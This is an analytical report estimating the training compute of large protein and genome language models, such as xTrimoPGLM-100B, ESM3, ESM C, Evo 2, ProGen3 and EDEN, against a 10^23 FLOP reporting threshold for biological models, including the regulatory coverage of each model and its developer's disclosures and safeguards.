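With C = 10^23, the formulas give about 44 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. ESM2-15B had a third as many parameters and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The experiments behind the formulas went only up to 10^21 FLOP, so this is a hundredfold extrapolation and the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, they suggest that a well-designed protein model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be considerably larger than ESM2-15B and would need a much bigger collection of distinct proteins.

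### xTrimoPGLM-100B, the first model clearly over

The company BioMap and Tsinghua University built such a collection for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. Its training set had about 940 million distinct sequences with roughly 200 billion amino acids, ten times as many as ESM2's. The model read 1 trillion tokens, or about five passes through the set. It had 6.7 times as many parameters as ESM2-15B but read only 1.2 times as many tokens, so nearly all of the increase in compute came from the larger network.

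The operation count is

6 × 100,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Chen and colleagues calculated 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B with their layer-by-layer method. Their charts use petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day of computation at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. In that unit, the 10^23 FLOP threshold is about 1,160 and xTrimoPGLM-100B's training compute is about 7,200.

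The hardware gives a second estimate. The team trained the model on 96 Nvidia machines with eight A100 chips each, 768 in total, between January 18 and June 30, 2023. That is 163 days, or 14.1 million seconds. With the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 30 percent, the estimate is

768 × 14,100,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about 1.6 times the operation count. The two figures would match if the chips had averaged 18 percent of their peak speed over the whole period, which is low for a large run but plausible. A run of more than five months on hundreds of chips loses time to failures and restarts, and the team may have used some of the machines for other work. Any recomputation would also have taken chip time without adding to the count.

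The count is probably the better of the two estimates, but xTrimoPGLM-100B is clearly over the line by either one. Even at 10 percent utilization, the hardware estimate would be 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. It would fall to 10^23 only if the chips had run at 3 percent of their peak speed for five months.

The true total may be higher. Chen and colleagues wrote in the July 2023 preprint that they were still training the model, and Epoch AI noted at the time that its own figure might therefore be too low. Each additional 100 billion tokens would add 6 × 10^22 FLOP, almost as much as the whole training of ESM2-15B. But a later version of the paper, *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), still gives a total of 1 trillion tokens, so either the extra training was short or the total excludes it.

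According to the later version, the team trained the model only to fill in hidden letters for the first 400 billion tokens. For the other 600 billion, 20 percent of the training was on that task and 80 percent was on generating stretches of sequence one letter at a time. The first stage took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to put the model over the line without the second. The model reached 10^23 FLOP after 167 billion tokens, a sixth of the total. If training went at a steady pace, that happened in mid-February 2023, more than eight months before the executive order created the threshold.

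It is unclear whether the order would have applied to a run like this a year later. Epoch AI describes BioMap as a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department's proposed rule covered only US persons and organizations. But the preprint lists BioMap Research in California, where several authors worked as interns, and the later version thanks Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI company, for the computing resources. A regulator would have had to decide which of these organizations developed the model.

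### What the extra compute bought

In the 2023 tests, which its developers ran, xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the best earlier methods on 13 of 15 tasks, such as predicting which parts of a protein touch or how stable it is. Many of its margins over ESM2-15B were small. In one set of tests, the team kept each language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. xTrimoPGLM-100B scored 76.9 percent at predicting contacts between amino acids, compared with 73.5 percent for ESM2-15B and 63.6 percent for ESM2-150M, which was trained with less than a five-hundredth of xTrimoPGLM-100B's compute. But ESM2-150M did best of the three at predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune-system molecules, scoring 91.4 compared with 87.2 for xTrimoPGLM-100B.

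The results on unfamiliar proteins are similar. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of a hidden amino acid are. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten candidates. On proteins with little resemblance to the training data, xTrimoPGLM-100B reached 10.81 and ESM2-15B 10.98. By then, xTrimoPGLM-100B had been trained on about 480 billion tokens with hidden letters, which takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP at its size, nearly four times the total training compute of ESM2-15B. The difference was larger on proteins closer to the training data, where xTrimoPGLM-100B reached 6.70 and ESM2-15B 7.25.

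Earlier growth had also brought modest improvements on at least one standard test. The review *Deep Learning for Genomics* compares how well models predict whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. The best ProtTrans model got 74.1 percent right on one set of test proteins, and ESM2 got 76.8 percent. Chen and colleagues note that MSA Transformer, with only 110 million parameters, predicts structures about as well as ESM2-15B because its input is groups of related proteins side by side. These results are further evidence that training compute is a poor guide to what a protein model can do.

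The team also used xTrimoPGLM-100B as the base of a structure predictor called xT-Fold, adding a structure-prediction module with only about 90 million parameters. Under the convention of including the base model's compute, xT-Fold also exceeds 10^23 FLOP, almost entirely because of the language model. Listing it separately would count one large training run twice, so it is better treated as part of xTrimoPGLM-100B. Meta's ESMFold is built the same way on a smaller scale. Its base model, ESM2-3B, took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, before any training on protein structures.

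### Galactica-120B, over 10^23 but mostly text

Galactica-120B, the scientific language model mentioned earlier, had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2022, when Taylor and colleagues presented it. Its biological data came from sources such as UniProt, a large protein database, and RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences for DNA, RNA and proteins. At 120 billion parameters, a model reaches the line after only 139 billion tokens:

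10^23 ÷ (6 × 120,000,000,000) = 1.39 × 10^11 tokens.

Most of its data was text, so the biological threshold would probably not have applied to it, and its training compute was far below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

A developer could even have exempted a model from the biological threshold by adding text to its training data. Training a model of Galactica's size on only 150 billion tokens of protein and DNA would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. Adding 200 billion tokens of ordinary text would more than double the compute and leave the amount of biological data unchanged, but the lower threshold would no longer apply because biology would be a minority of the data.

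A stricter rule could have counted only the operations spent on biological tokens, but the order didn't include one. Such a rule would have required developers to report the mix of their training data, which outsiders often can't check.

Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, on instructions about proteins. Epoch AI lists the result, Llama-molinst-protein-7b, as a model with some biological ability whose training was not primarily biological. Under the usual convention, its compute includes all of LLaMA's original training, which was on text. Counting only the fine-tuning would make the biological share much larger but the compute much smaller. Galactica-120B and models like it therefore don't belong in a count of biological models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

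### Epoch AI's first count

In early 2024, Epoch AI published a first count of biological models against the new threshold. Its dataset covered nearly a hundred models, and a chart showed the training compute of 46 of them, released between 2018 and 2023. One model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the threshold by a factor of six. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it, with at least 10^22 FLOP.

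The finding that only one model was clearly over 10^23 FLOP agrees with the calculations above. The size of the group just below is less certain. Figures from Chen and colleagues put five models in the table between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP: the two ProtT5 models, ProGen2-xlarge, ESM2-3B and ESM2-15B. Epoch AI's estimates add ProtBERT and the Nucleotide Transformer, and ESMFold is an eighth if the compute used to train ESM2-3B is counted toward it. Small differences in method can move a model in or out of the group. Ankh-large is in it by the simple count (1.1 × 10^22 FLOP) but not by the layer-by-layer count (6.5 × 10^21). The Nucleotide Transformer is in it only if the hardware estimate gets some weight.

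Most of these models were still far below 10^23 FLOP. ProGen2-xlarge, for example, would have needed about seven times its compute to reach that threshold. But Epoch AI found that training compute for biological models had been growing by a factor of 8 to 10 each year, and at that rate it would take only about a year to go from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

The count also covers only models that developers had made public in some form. Epoch AI collected them from research papers, benchmark leaderboards, entries in structure-prediction competitions and popular downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A large protein model that a company trained for its own drug research and never described would not be in the dataset. Only one publicly known model had clearly exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but the true number may have been higher.

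## 2024: ESM3 and other models trained while the rule stood

In August 2023, Meta disbanded the team of about a dozen scientists behind its protein language models. The team's leader, Alexander Rives, founded a startup called EvolutionaryScale and raised $142 million for it (Goldman, 2024, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*). The company launched on June 25, 2024, according to Amazon (2024), one of its investors, and presented its first model, ESM3, the same day.

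EvolutionaryScale said in its launch announcement, now online as *ESM3* from the research organization Biohub, that it trained the model with more than 10^24 FLOP, ten times the reporting threshold. This appears to be the first time a developer announced a biological model above the threshold while the order was in force. Chen and colleagues published a total for xTrimoPGLM-100B in 2023, before the threshold existed.

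ESM3 is a protein language model that also takes in and generates structures. For each amino acid in a protein, it can take up to seven kinds of input, including the amino acid's letter, its position in space, a token that summarizes the local shape, and keywords about what that part of the protein does. It is trained to fill in parts of this information that have been hidden. A user can therefore specify part of a protein, such as a few atoms that must be close together, and have ESM3 generate the rest.

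### The exact figure, and how to check it

The exact number is in the supplement to the *Science* paper, Hayes and Rives (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*. The largest ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale trained it for 430,000 steps with 4,194,304 tokens in each. That makes 1.80 trillion tokens, so the count is

6 × 98,500,000,000 × 1,804,000,000,000 = 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP,

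which is the total that Hayes and Rives give.

EvolutionaryScale's home page lists 771 billion unique tokens (the supplement has 768 billion), and a single pass over that many would take only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training took much more compute because tokens were repeated. The model processed 1.80 trillion in total, about 2.35 times the number of unique ones.

The figure of 2.35 passes is too low because the unique tokens include some amino acids more than once. Of the 768 billion unique tokens, 484 billion are sequence tokens, 178 billion are structure tokens and 106 billion are annotation tokens. The annotation total exactly equals the combined size of the UniRef and MGnify sequence databases, so those amino acids count once as sequence and again as annotation. The structure total is three times the number of amino acids in the structure datasets, probably because each one has three structure-related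 labels. ESM3 adds up all the information about an amino acid before sending it through the main network, so extra labels hardly change the compute. If each amino acid in the listed datasets counts once, there are about 544 billion, and the model made about 3.3 passes on average.

The remaining uncertainties in the compute total mostly point upward:

- The developers' total matches the simple count, so it seems to leave out attention. At ESM3's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, attention would add about 6 percent.
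- Recomputing the whole forward pass would raise the total to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.
- EvolutionaryScale also trained several smaller networks, including one with about 600 million parameters that turns structure tokens back into atomic positions. Even a trillion tokens through that network would add only 0.3 percent.

Nearly all of the 236 million structures in the training data are predictions by AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold. Estimates of training compute usually exclude the compute used to make such predictions, just as they exclude the teacher model's compute in distillation.

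A full hardware estimate isn't possible because NVIDIA names the chips (H100s) and the computing cluster (Andromeda), but the announcements don't include the number of chips or the length of the run. The total is plausible for a single cluster. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the run would take about 31,000 chip-days, or a month on roughly 1,000 chips. EvolutionaryScale used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which H100s process faster, so the actual run may have needed less time.

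ESM3 clearly exceeded 10^23 FLOP. It would fall below that threshold only if its developers had overestimated its compute by more than a factor of ten, and anyone can repeat their calculation from their table. ESM3 took about 1.7 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which supports EvolutionaryScale's belief that no earlier biological model had used more. The two networks are almost the same size, so the increase came from training on more tokens.

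### The smaller versions of ESM3

EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes, usually called 1.4B, 7B and 98B. It also trained the smallest size for four times as long, because a small model trained on more data still takes little compute for other researchers to run. One of the longer-trained versions is ESM3-open, whose weights anyone can download.

| Version | Parameters | Tokens read | Simple count (FLOP) | Hayes and Rives (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 |
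|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 79 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 6.72 × 10^20 | 0.7% |
| 1.4B, trained longer | 1.4 billion | 315 billion | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% |
| 7B | 7.7 billion | 551 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.47 × 10^22 | 25% |
| 98B | 98.5 billion | 1,804 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1,070% |

Only the 98B version of ESM3 was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it passed that threshold early in training, after about 169 billion tokens. The 7B version used a quarter of the threshold compute, so "ESM3" alone is ambiguous in a list of large models. Most outside researchers who run ESM3 on their own computers use a version trained with less than a thirtieth of the threshold compute.

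The extra compute improved some abilities much more than others. On one set of test proteins, Hayes and Rives measured how precisely each version predicts which amino acids touch. The 1.4B version scored 0.76, the 7B version 0.82 and the 98B version 0.85, so the 43-fold increase in compute from the 7B to the 98B version raised the score by 0.03. ESM2-3B scored 0.75 on the same test, although training it took 27 times as much compute as training the 1.4B version of ESM3.

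The gains were larger in a design task, where the model has to build a protein around a few amino acids that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded shape. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the three versions solved 15, 19 and 27 percent. EvolutionaryScale then trained them further on examples of better and worse designs, and the scores rose to 19, 37 and 66 percent. The largest model improved most, and it needed this extra training to beat RFdiffusion, a specialized design model that solved 48 percent.

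### What EvolutionaryScale disclosed

The largest ESM3 fits the order's criteria unusually well. Its developer is American, it has far more than "tens of billions" of parameters, and 63 percent of its unique training tokens are protein sequences. Some of those sequences are synthetic, which EvolutionaryScale generated for known shapes using a small model. Without them, natural sequences still make up 51 percent of the tokens.

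Most or all of ESM3's training probably happened after the order took effect on October 30, 2023. The sequence data runs to the end of July 2023, Meta closed the team in August, and EvolutionaryScale announced the finished model in June 2024. The company hasn't published the start date, so an early part of the run could have come before the order.

It is harder to establish whether EvolutionaryScale filed a report. Its announcement mentions neither the executive order nor a filing. It does include a framework for responsible development, in which the company promises to assess risks before releasing a model, adopt safeguards, and work with people in government "to keep them informed". A company can keep officials informed through meetings and emails, whereas the order required reports with specific details about training, security and testing. Those reports went to the government, so a company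 could have filed one without telling the public.

EvolutionaryScale did publish some of the same kinds of information. The supplement gives the training compute, data sources and network design, which is more than most developers disclose. It also reports safety tests of ESM3-open. The company removed data related to viruses before training that version, then compared it with an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered data.

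The filter worked roughly as intended. Hayes and Rives measured how well each model's predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17, about what a simple table of common amino-acid substitutions achieves. For other proteins it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. The effect on structure prediction was smaller, with accuracy on viral proteins falling from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

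These results provide little evidence about the model that crossed the threshold, since ESM3-open took about 400 times less compute to train than that model did. Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards of any kind in fewer than 3 percent of the models in Epoch AI's biology dataset, though more often in the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3.

### ESM C 6B, over the line with six billion parameters

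In December 2024, EvolutionaryScale released a second family of protein models, ESM Cambrian (ESM C). Unlike ESM3, these models learn only from sequences, and they are meant to produce numerical descriptions of proteins that other software can use. The three models have 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters.

EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* gives the training details for each. All three models trained for 1.5 million steps with about 4.2 million tokens per step. If the exact batch size was the same as for the largest ESM3, that makes 6.29 trillion tokens. The parameters can be checked as well, because a standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² of them. The largest ESM C has 80 layers with a width of 2,560, so it has about

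12 × 80 × 2,560² = 6.29 billion parameters,

and its training compute is

6 × 6,290,000,000 × 6,290,000,000,000 = 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP.

EvolutionaryScale gives the same figure. Its numbers for the smaller sizes also agree with the count to within about 1 percent. But a later copy of the page, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, has different totals for the two larger models:

| Size | Parameters, from the layers | Count (FLOP) | EvolutionaryScale (FLOP) | Biohub (FLOP) |
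|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 332 million | 1.25 × 10^22 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 1.26 × 10^22 |
| 600M | 573 million | 2.16 × 10^22 | 2.17 × 10^22 | 1.26 × 10^22 |
| 6B | 6.29 billion | 2.37 × 10^23 | 2.37 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^22 |

Biohub's version, revised on September 2, 2026, lists 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP for all three sizes. That can't be right, because the largest network has 19 times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on the same number of tokens. Someone probably copied the first value across the row when moving the page to the new site. The listed figure for the 6B model is an eighth of the threshold, but the model's training compute was 2.4 times the threshold.

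ESM C 6B almost certainly exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but it still counts as borderline under the definition used for the other models because its total of 2.37 × 10^23 is within a factor of three of the threshold. With the error range of Epoch AI's Confident class, the chance that it is over would be about 90 percent. The real chance is higher because the developer has published the number of training steps, the batch size and the shape of the network, and these details are consistent with each other. Including attention would raise the total slightly, to about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

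ESM C reached 10^23 FLOP with about a sixteenth as many parameters as ESM3 but 3.5 times as many training tokens. The three databases used for both models contain about 416 billion tokens in total, based on sizes given by Hayes and Rives. If EvolutionaryScale prepared the databases in the same way for both families, ESM C made about 15 passes through the data. Much of its compute would then have gone into training repeatedly on the same proteins, as it had for ESM2-15B.

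ESM C 6B exceeded the order's compute threshold for biological models, but its 6 billion parameters fall short of the "tens of billions" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A narrow reading of the order would therefore have excluded it.

### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Training compute is harder to estimate for the best-known biological models of the period. AlphaFold 2, from 2021, predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers their complexes with other molecules such as DNA. The simple count doesn't work for either because much of their computation is on pairs of positions, so an estimate has to start from the chips used and the training time.

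Epoch AI found, in a rough comparison, that the top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as the top specialized models, a group that includes AlphaFold. The largest protein language models of 2021 were the two ProtT5 models, at 1.7 and 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would put AlphaFold 2 at about 2 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of ten, AlphaFold 2 would still be under the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

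The same reasoning is much less conclusive for AlphaFold 3. A tenth of xTrimoPGLM-100B's compute is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold, but a tenth of ESM3's is 1.1 × 10^23, which is just above it. The one-tenth ratio also describes two groups of models and may not hold for AlphaFold 3 in particular. The model is best treated as borderline until its compute is properly estimated from its training hardware. A run on A100 chips at 30 percent utilization needs about 12,400 chip-days to reach 10^23 FLOP, or 256 chips for 48 days.

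AlphaFold 3 also may not have counted as a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", because it takes sequences as input but also learns from known structures. Epoch AI included structure predictors when it applied the threshold, but a company could reasonably have argued that the rule didn't cover them.

AlphaFold 2 also shows that the threshold is a poor guide to how well a model predicts structures. Hayes and Rives compared it with ESM3 on proteins from the structure-prediction competition CASP14, scoring accuracy on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold 2, which is far below the threshold, scored 0.857. The largest ESM3 scored 0.724, although it probably took several hundred times as much compute to train. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ESM3, which predicts a structure from a single sequence, while AlphaFold 2 also uses related sequences from other organisms.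 But AlphaFold 2 was still the better choice for a user who only wanted the most accurate structure.

### The count in January 2025

When President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, three publicly known biological models had best estimates of training compute above 10^23 FLOP. xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 were clearly above that level, and ESM C 6B almost certainly was.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position | Trained under the order? |
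|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6.2 × 10^23 | Clearly over | No, it passed the line in early 2023 |
| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10^24 | Clearly over | Yes, probably for most or all of the run |
| ESM C 6B | 2.37 × 10^23 | Borderline, almost certainly over | Probably, though the start date isn't public |
| AlphaFold 3 | Roughly 10^23 or less | Borderline | Unclear, but released under it |
| ESM2-15B | 7.8 × 10^22 | Borderline, probably under | No, released in 2022 |

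Three is a minimum count. Epoch AI notes that its list of models above 10^23 FLOP depends on what developers make public. BioMap's later xTrimo models could also raise the count, which leaves out any model that was still in training, or finished but unannounced, on the day of the revocation.

EvolutionaryScale developed both models that probably crossed the biological threshold while the order was in force. On the narrow reading, which excludes ESM C 6B, the threshold may have applied to only one publicly known model, ESM3 98B.

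## 2025 and 2026: genome models, newer protein models and the count so far

In February 2025, a month after the revocation, Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, released Evo 2, a genome language model built with NVIDIA and several universities. Evo 2 took about twice as much compute as ESM3 and more than any model in the January 2025 count, which did not include it. A training run of that size takes weeks, and the developers then had to test the model, so most or all of the training probably happened while the order was in force. However, the order addressed companies, and a research institute might have argued that it did not have to report.

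### Evo 2 40B

Evo 2 treats each DNA letter as one token. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion letters, which gives

6 × 40,300,000,000 × 9,300,000,000,000 = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives exactly the same total, but this is weak confirmation because they seem to have used the same formula. Their comparison table can also mislead readers, because its token figure for ESM3 counts only unique tokens.

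Evo 2 isn't a plain transformer. Its design, StripedHyena 2, mixes attention layers with three kinds of convolution layers, which can break the rule of six operations per parameter. But the convolution filters are a tiny part of the network, and nearly all the parameters are in ordinary matrices that process each letter once. The published dimensions are 50 layers with a width of 8,192 and an inner width of 22,528. With the usual arrangement of matrices, that makes

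50 × (4 × 8,192² + 3 × 8,192 × 22,528) = 41.1 billion parameters,

within 2 percent of the stated size. A filter 128 letters long takes about 2 million operations per letter in the forward pass, while the matrices in the same layer take about 1.6 billion. The simple count should therefore be nearly as good for Evo 2 as for a transformer.

Sequence length is a larger source of error, and Brixi and colleagues note that their totals leave it out. It hardly matters for most of the training, because Evo 2 40B was trained on 6.6 trillion letters in stretches of 1,024 and another 1.1 trillion in stretches of 8,192. The remaining 1.6 trillion or so came in a final phase, in which the developers lengthened the stretches in stages to about a million letters. At that length, each attention layer adds about 43 percent to the simple count. If one layer in seven used attention and the whole final phase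 ran at full length, the total would rise to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The real increase must be smaller, since only the last stage reached a million letters.

The hardware offers a rough independent check. Particle.news' *Evo 2, an Open DNA Foundation Model, Debuts in Nature*, a news summary, describes months of training on more than 2,000 H100 chips. Two months at 30 percent utilization would be

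2,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 1.4 times the count. "Months" is vague and the report is second-hand, but the result is in the right range. Evo 2 40B is over the line by a factor of more than 20 on any of these estimates.

Repetitive DNA counts in full toward the compute total. The developers gave it a tenth of the normal weight when they scored the model's errors, but the network still does the full amount of arithmetic on those letters. There is also little blank padding to subtract, because the developers packed sequences together to fill each training example.

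Evo 2 40B has 41 percent as many parameters as the largest ESM3 but was trained on about five times as many tokens. This was possible because there is more DNA data than protein data. The training set for Evo 2 contains more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA, compared with about 2 trillion amino acids in all the public protein databases together. Evo 2 40B was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, or little more than one pass through its data on average, whereas ESM C was trained for about 15 passes through its proteins.

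### Evo 2 7B and the first Evo

The smaller version of Evo 2 is the closest call of all. Arc Institute calls it Evo 2 7B, and it read 2.4 trillion letters. Taking the name literally gives

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 2,400,000,000,000 = 1.01 × 10^23 FLOP,

just over the line. But the name rounds the size up. The network has 6.5 billion parameters, and with that number the count is 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under.

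Counting attention could put Evo 2 7B back over 10^23 FLOP. The simple count is 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP short of that threshold. But the model also trained on stretches of up to a million letters, and at that length each attention layer adds about 5 × 10^10 operations per letter. With five attention layers, training on 25 billion letters at that length, about 1 percent of the total, would make up the difference. Evo 2 7B is therefore borderline. Arc Institute also released a version with 1.1 billion parameters, which read a trillion letters and is well below the threshold at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

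The first Evo, from 2024, was much smaller. Brixi and colleagues list it with 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP. If 300 billion is the size of the dataset, as ESM3's token figure in the same table is, then 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP is the compute for one pass through the data, and Evo 1 would have needed eight passes to reach 10^23 FLOP. Evo 2 40B took about 180 times as much compute as that single pass.

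The extra compute greatly improved some abilities. Brixi and colleagues gave the models the beginning of the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with very little DNA, and had them generate the rest. Nearly 70 percent of the genes that Evo 2 40B generated resembled known protein families, compared with 18 percent for a version of Evo 1. But Evo 2 only matched Evo 1 at predicting which genes are essential to bacteria and their viruses.

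They also tested whether models can distinguish harmful mutations in human DNA from harmless ones. For single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins, Evo 2 40B came fourth and Evo 2 7B fifth, although the larger version was trained with 24 times as much compute. One of the three models ahead of them was ESM-1b, Meta's early protein model with 650 million parameters. Evo 2 beat the other models on mutations outside the coding regions, which protein models can't assess.

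Anyone can download Evo 2 40B, while the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM3 kept theirs closed. Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from Evo 2's training data, and the model's scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task might get around this protection. Such training could cost very little, since the expensive initial training is already done.

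### ProGen3

Profluent, a company that uses AI to design proteins, released the protein model ProGen3 on April 16, 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*, reported the company's claim that protein models, like text models, improve predictably as they grow. According to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3*, the largest version has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The dataset has 1.1 trillion amino acids, so training covered it about 1.4 times.

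Multiplying these numbers in the usual way gives 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the line. That is too high, because each token passes through only part of the network. The paper, *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, describes the models as sparse, and Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too*, from an investor's blog, specifies a mixture of experts. Profluent puts the speedup from this design at a factor of four. If that means each token uses a quarter of the parameters, the count is

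6 × 11,500,000,000 × 1,500,000,000,000 = 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP.

ProGen3 is almost exactly at the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which it crosses if more than 24 percent of its parameters are active for each token. The speedup is too imprecise to settle whether it does. Sending tokens to different experts takes time, so a network that runs four times as fast may use less than a quarter of its parameters. Profluent may also have compared ProGen3 with a smaller ordinary network of equal quality, which would lower the estimate further. Including attention, which the count leaves out, would raise the estimate.

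ProGen3 is borderline on almost any plausible estimate of how many of its parameters are active. Its training compute is within a factor of three of 10^23 FLOP if that share is between 8 and 72 percent. Only an estimate that ignores the model's sparse design puts it clearly over the threshold.

### Biohub's models of 2026

Biohub took over EvolutionaryScale and made Alexander Rives its head of science, according to *ESM*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast interview with him. In 2026, Biohub released the protein language model ESMC, the structure predictor ESMFold2, and a large atlas of proteins.

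ESMC is the ESM C family from December 2024 under a slightly different name, so counting both releases would count the same training run twice. Biohub's *ESMC*, the page that accompanies the downloadable model, describes a 6-billion-parameter network with 80 layers and 1.5 million training steps. It lists the same three protein databases as EvolutionaryScale's original announcement, with the same number of sequence clusters in each. Total training compute is again 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP.

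The page gives a separate total for each model size, which confirms that the identical figures in Biohub's copy of the old announcement were a copying error.

Biohub trained the new ESMFold2 on top of ESMC 6B, a language model whose parameters it kept frozen. Under the convention of including the base model's training compute, ESMFold2 took at least 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP. Running a frozen model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass through it, so even running 100 billion tokens through ESMC would add only about half a percent. Training the structure module also took compute, but nearly all of ESMFold2's known total comes from ESMC 6B, which EvolutionaryScale finished in 2024.

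### EDEN

The second-largest known run belongs to Basecamp Research, a UK company that collects microbial DNA from around the world. Its genome models are called EDEN, and The Decoder's *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI-generated drug candidates* gives the largest 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion training tokens, with no human DNA among them. The count is

6 × 28,000,000,000 × 9,700,000,000,000 = 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP.

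Basecamp Research announced a higher figure in January 2026, 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of tokens, which the company puts at "over 10 trillion", could explain part of the gap, but exactly 10 trillion would bring the count to only 1.68 × 10^24. Including the computation for attention could explain more. In a standard transformer with 28 billion parameters and 48 layers, attention adds roughly a fifth at a sequence length of 8,192 letters, and the announced figure is a fifth above the count. This is a guess about how the company calculated its total, but it would reconcile the two numbers.

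Basecamp Research trained EDEN on 1,008 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. At 40 percent utilization, they would need about 57 days to perform the announced 1.95 × 10^24 operations, which is a plausible length for such a run. Even if the announced total were six times too high, EDEN would still be clearly above 10^23 FLOP.

The company also called EDEN "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", but Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much as EDEN. That estimate is speculative, but even the low end of its range, 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, is four times EDEN's total.

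EDEN's results also conflict with earlier ones on which architecture benefits most from scaling. Arc Institute's *Evo* reported an experiment with more than 300 small models, in which transformers improved less with added compute than StripedHyena did when they read DNA one letter at a time. The EDEN paper, *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, found that transformers gained most from growing larger, ahead of a design based on Hyena (the type of convolution in Evo 2) and another called Mamba.

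The two experiments may not conflict. Arc Institute's models had at most 1 billion parameters, while Basecamp Research compared designs at 7 billion, and transformers may outperform the other designs only at larger sizes. The experiments also used different data and some different tests. A return to transformers would make compute easier to estimate, because the calculation is simpler for attention than for a mixture of several kinds of layer.

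The 7-billion-parameter EDEN models could also have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A model of that size passes this threshold after 2.4 trillion training tokens, a quarter of the number used for the largest EDEN model. They can't be included in the table without a token count for each model.

### Every model over or near the line

The table covers publicly known biological models whose estimated training compute is over 10^23 FLOP or within a factor of three of it. It lists each training run once, so structure predictors and fine-tuned versions that reuse a language model don't get their own rows.

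| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters | Tokens read | Estimate (FLOP) | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtT5-XXL | 2021 | ProtTrans project | 11 billion | 1.04 trillion | 3.7 × 10^22 | Layer-by-layer count | Borderline, almost certainly under |
| ESM2-15B | 2022 | Meta | 15 billion | 864 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 | Simple count | Borderline, probably under |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.2 × 10^23 | Reported, agrees with count | Clearly over |
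| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Not used | Not used | Roughly 10^23 or less | Comparison with language models | Borderline |
| ESM3 98B | June 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | 98.5 billion | 1.80 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Reported, agrees with count | Clearly over |
| ESM C 6B | December 2024 | EvolutionaryScale | 6.3 billion | 6.29 trillion | 2.37 × 10^23 | Reported, agrees with count | Borderline, almost certainly over |
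| Evo 2 40B | February 2025 | Arc Institute and partners | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Reported, agrees with count | Clearly over |
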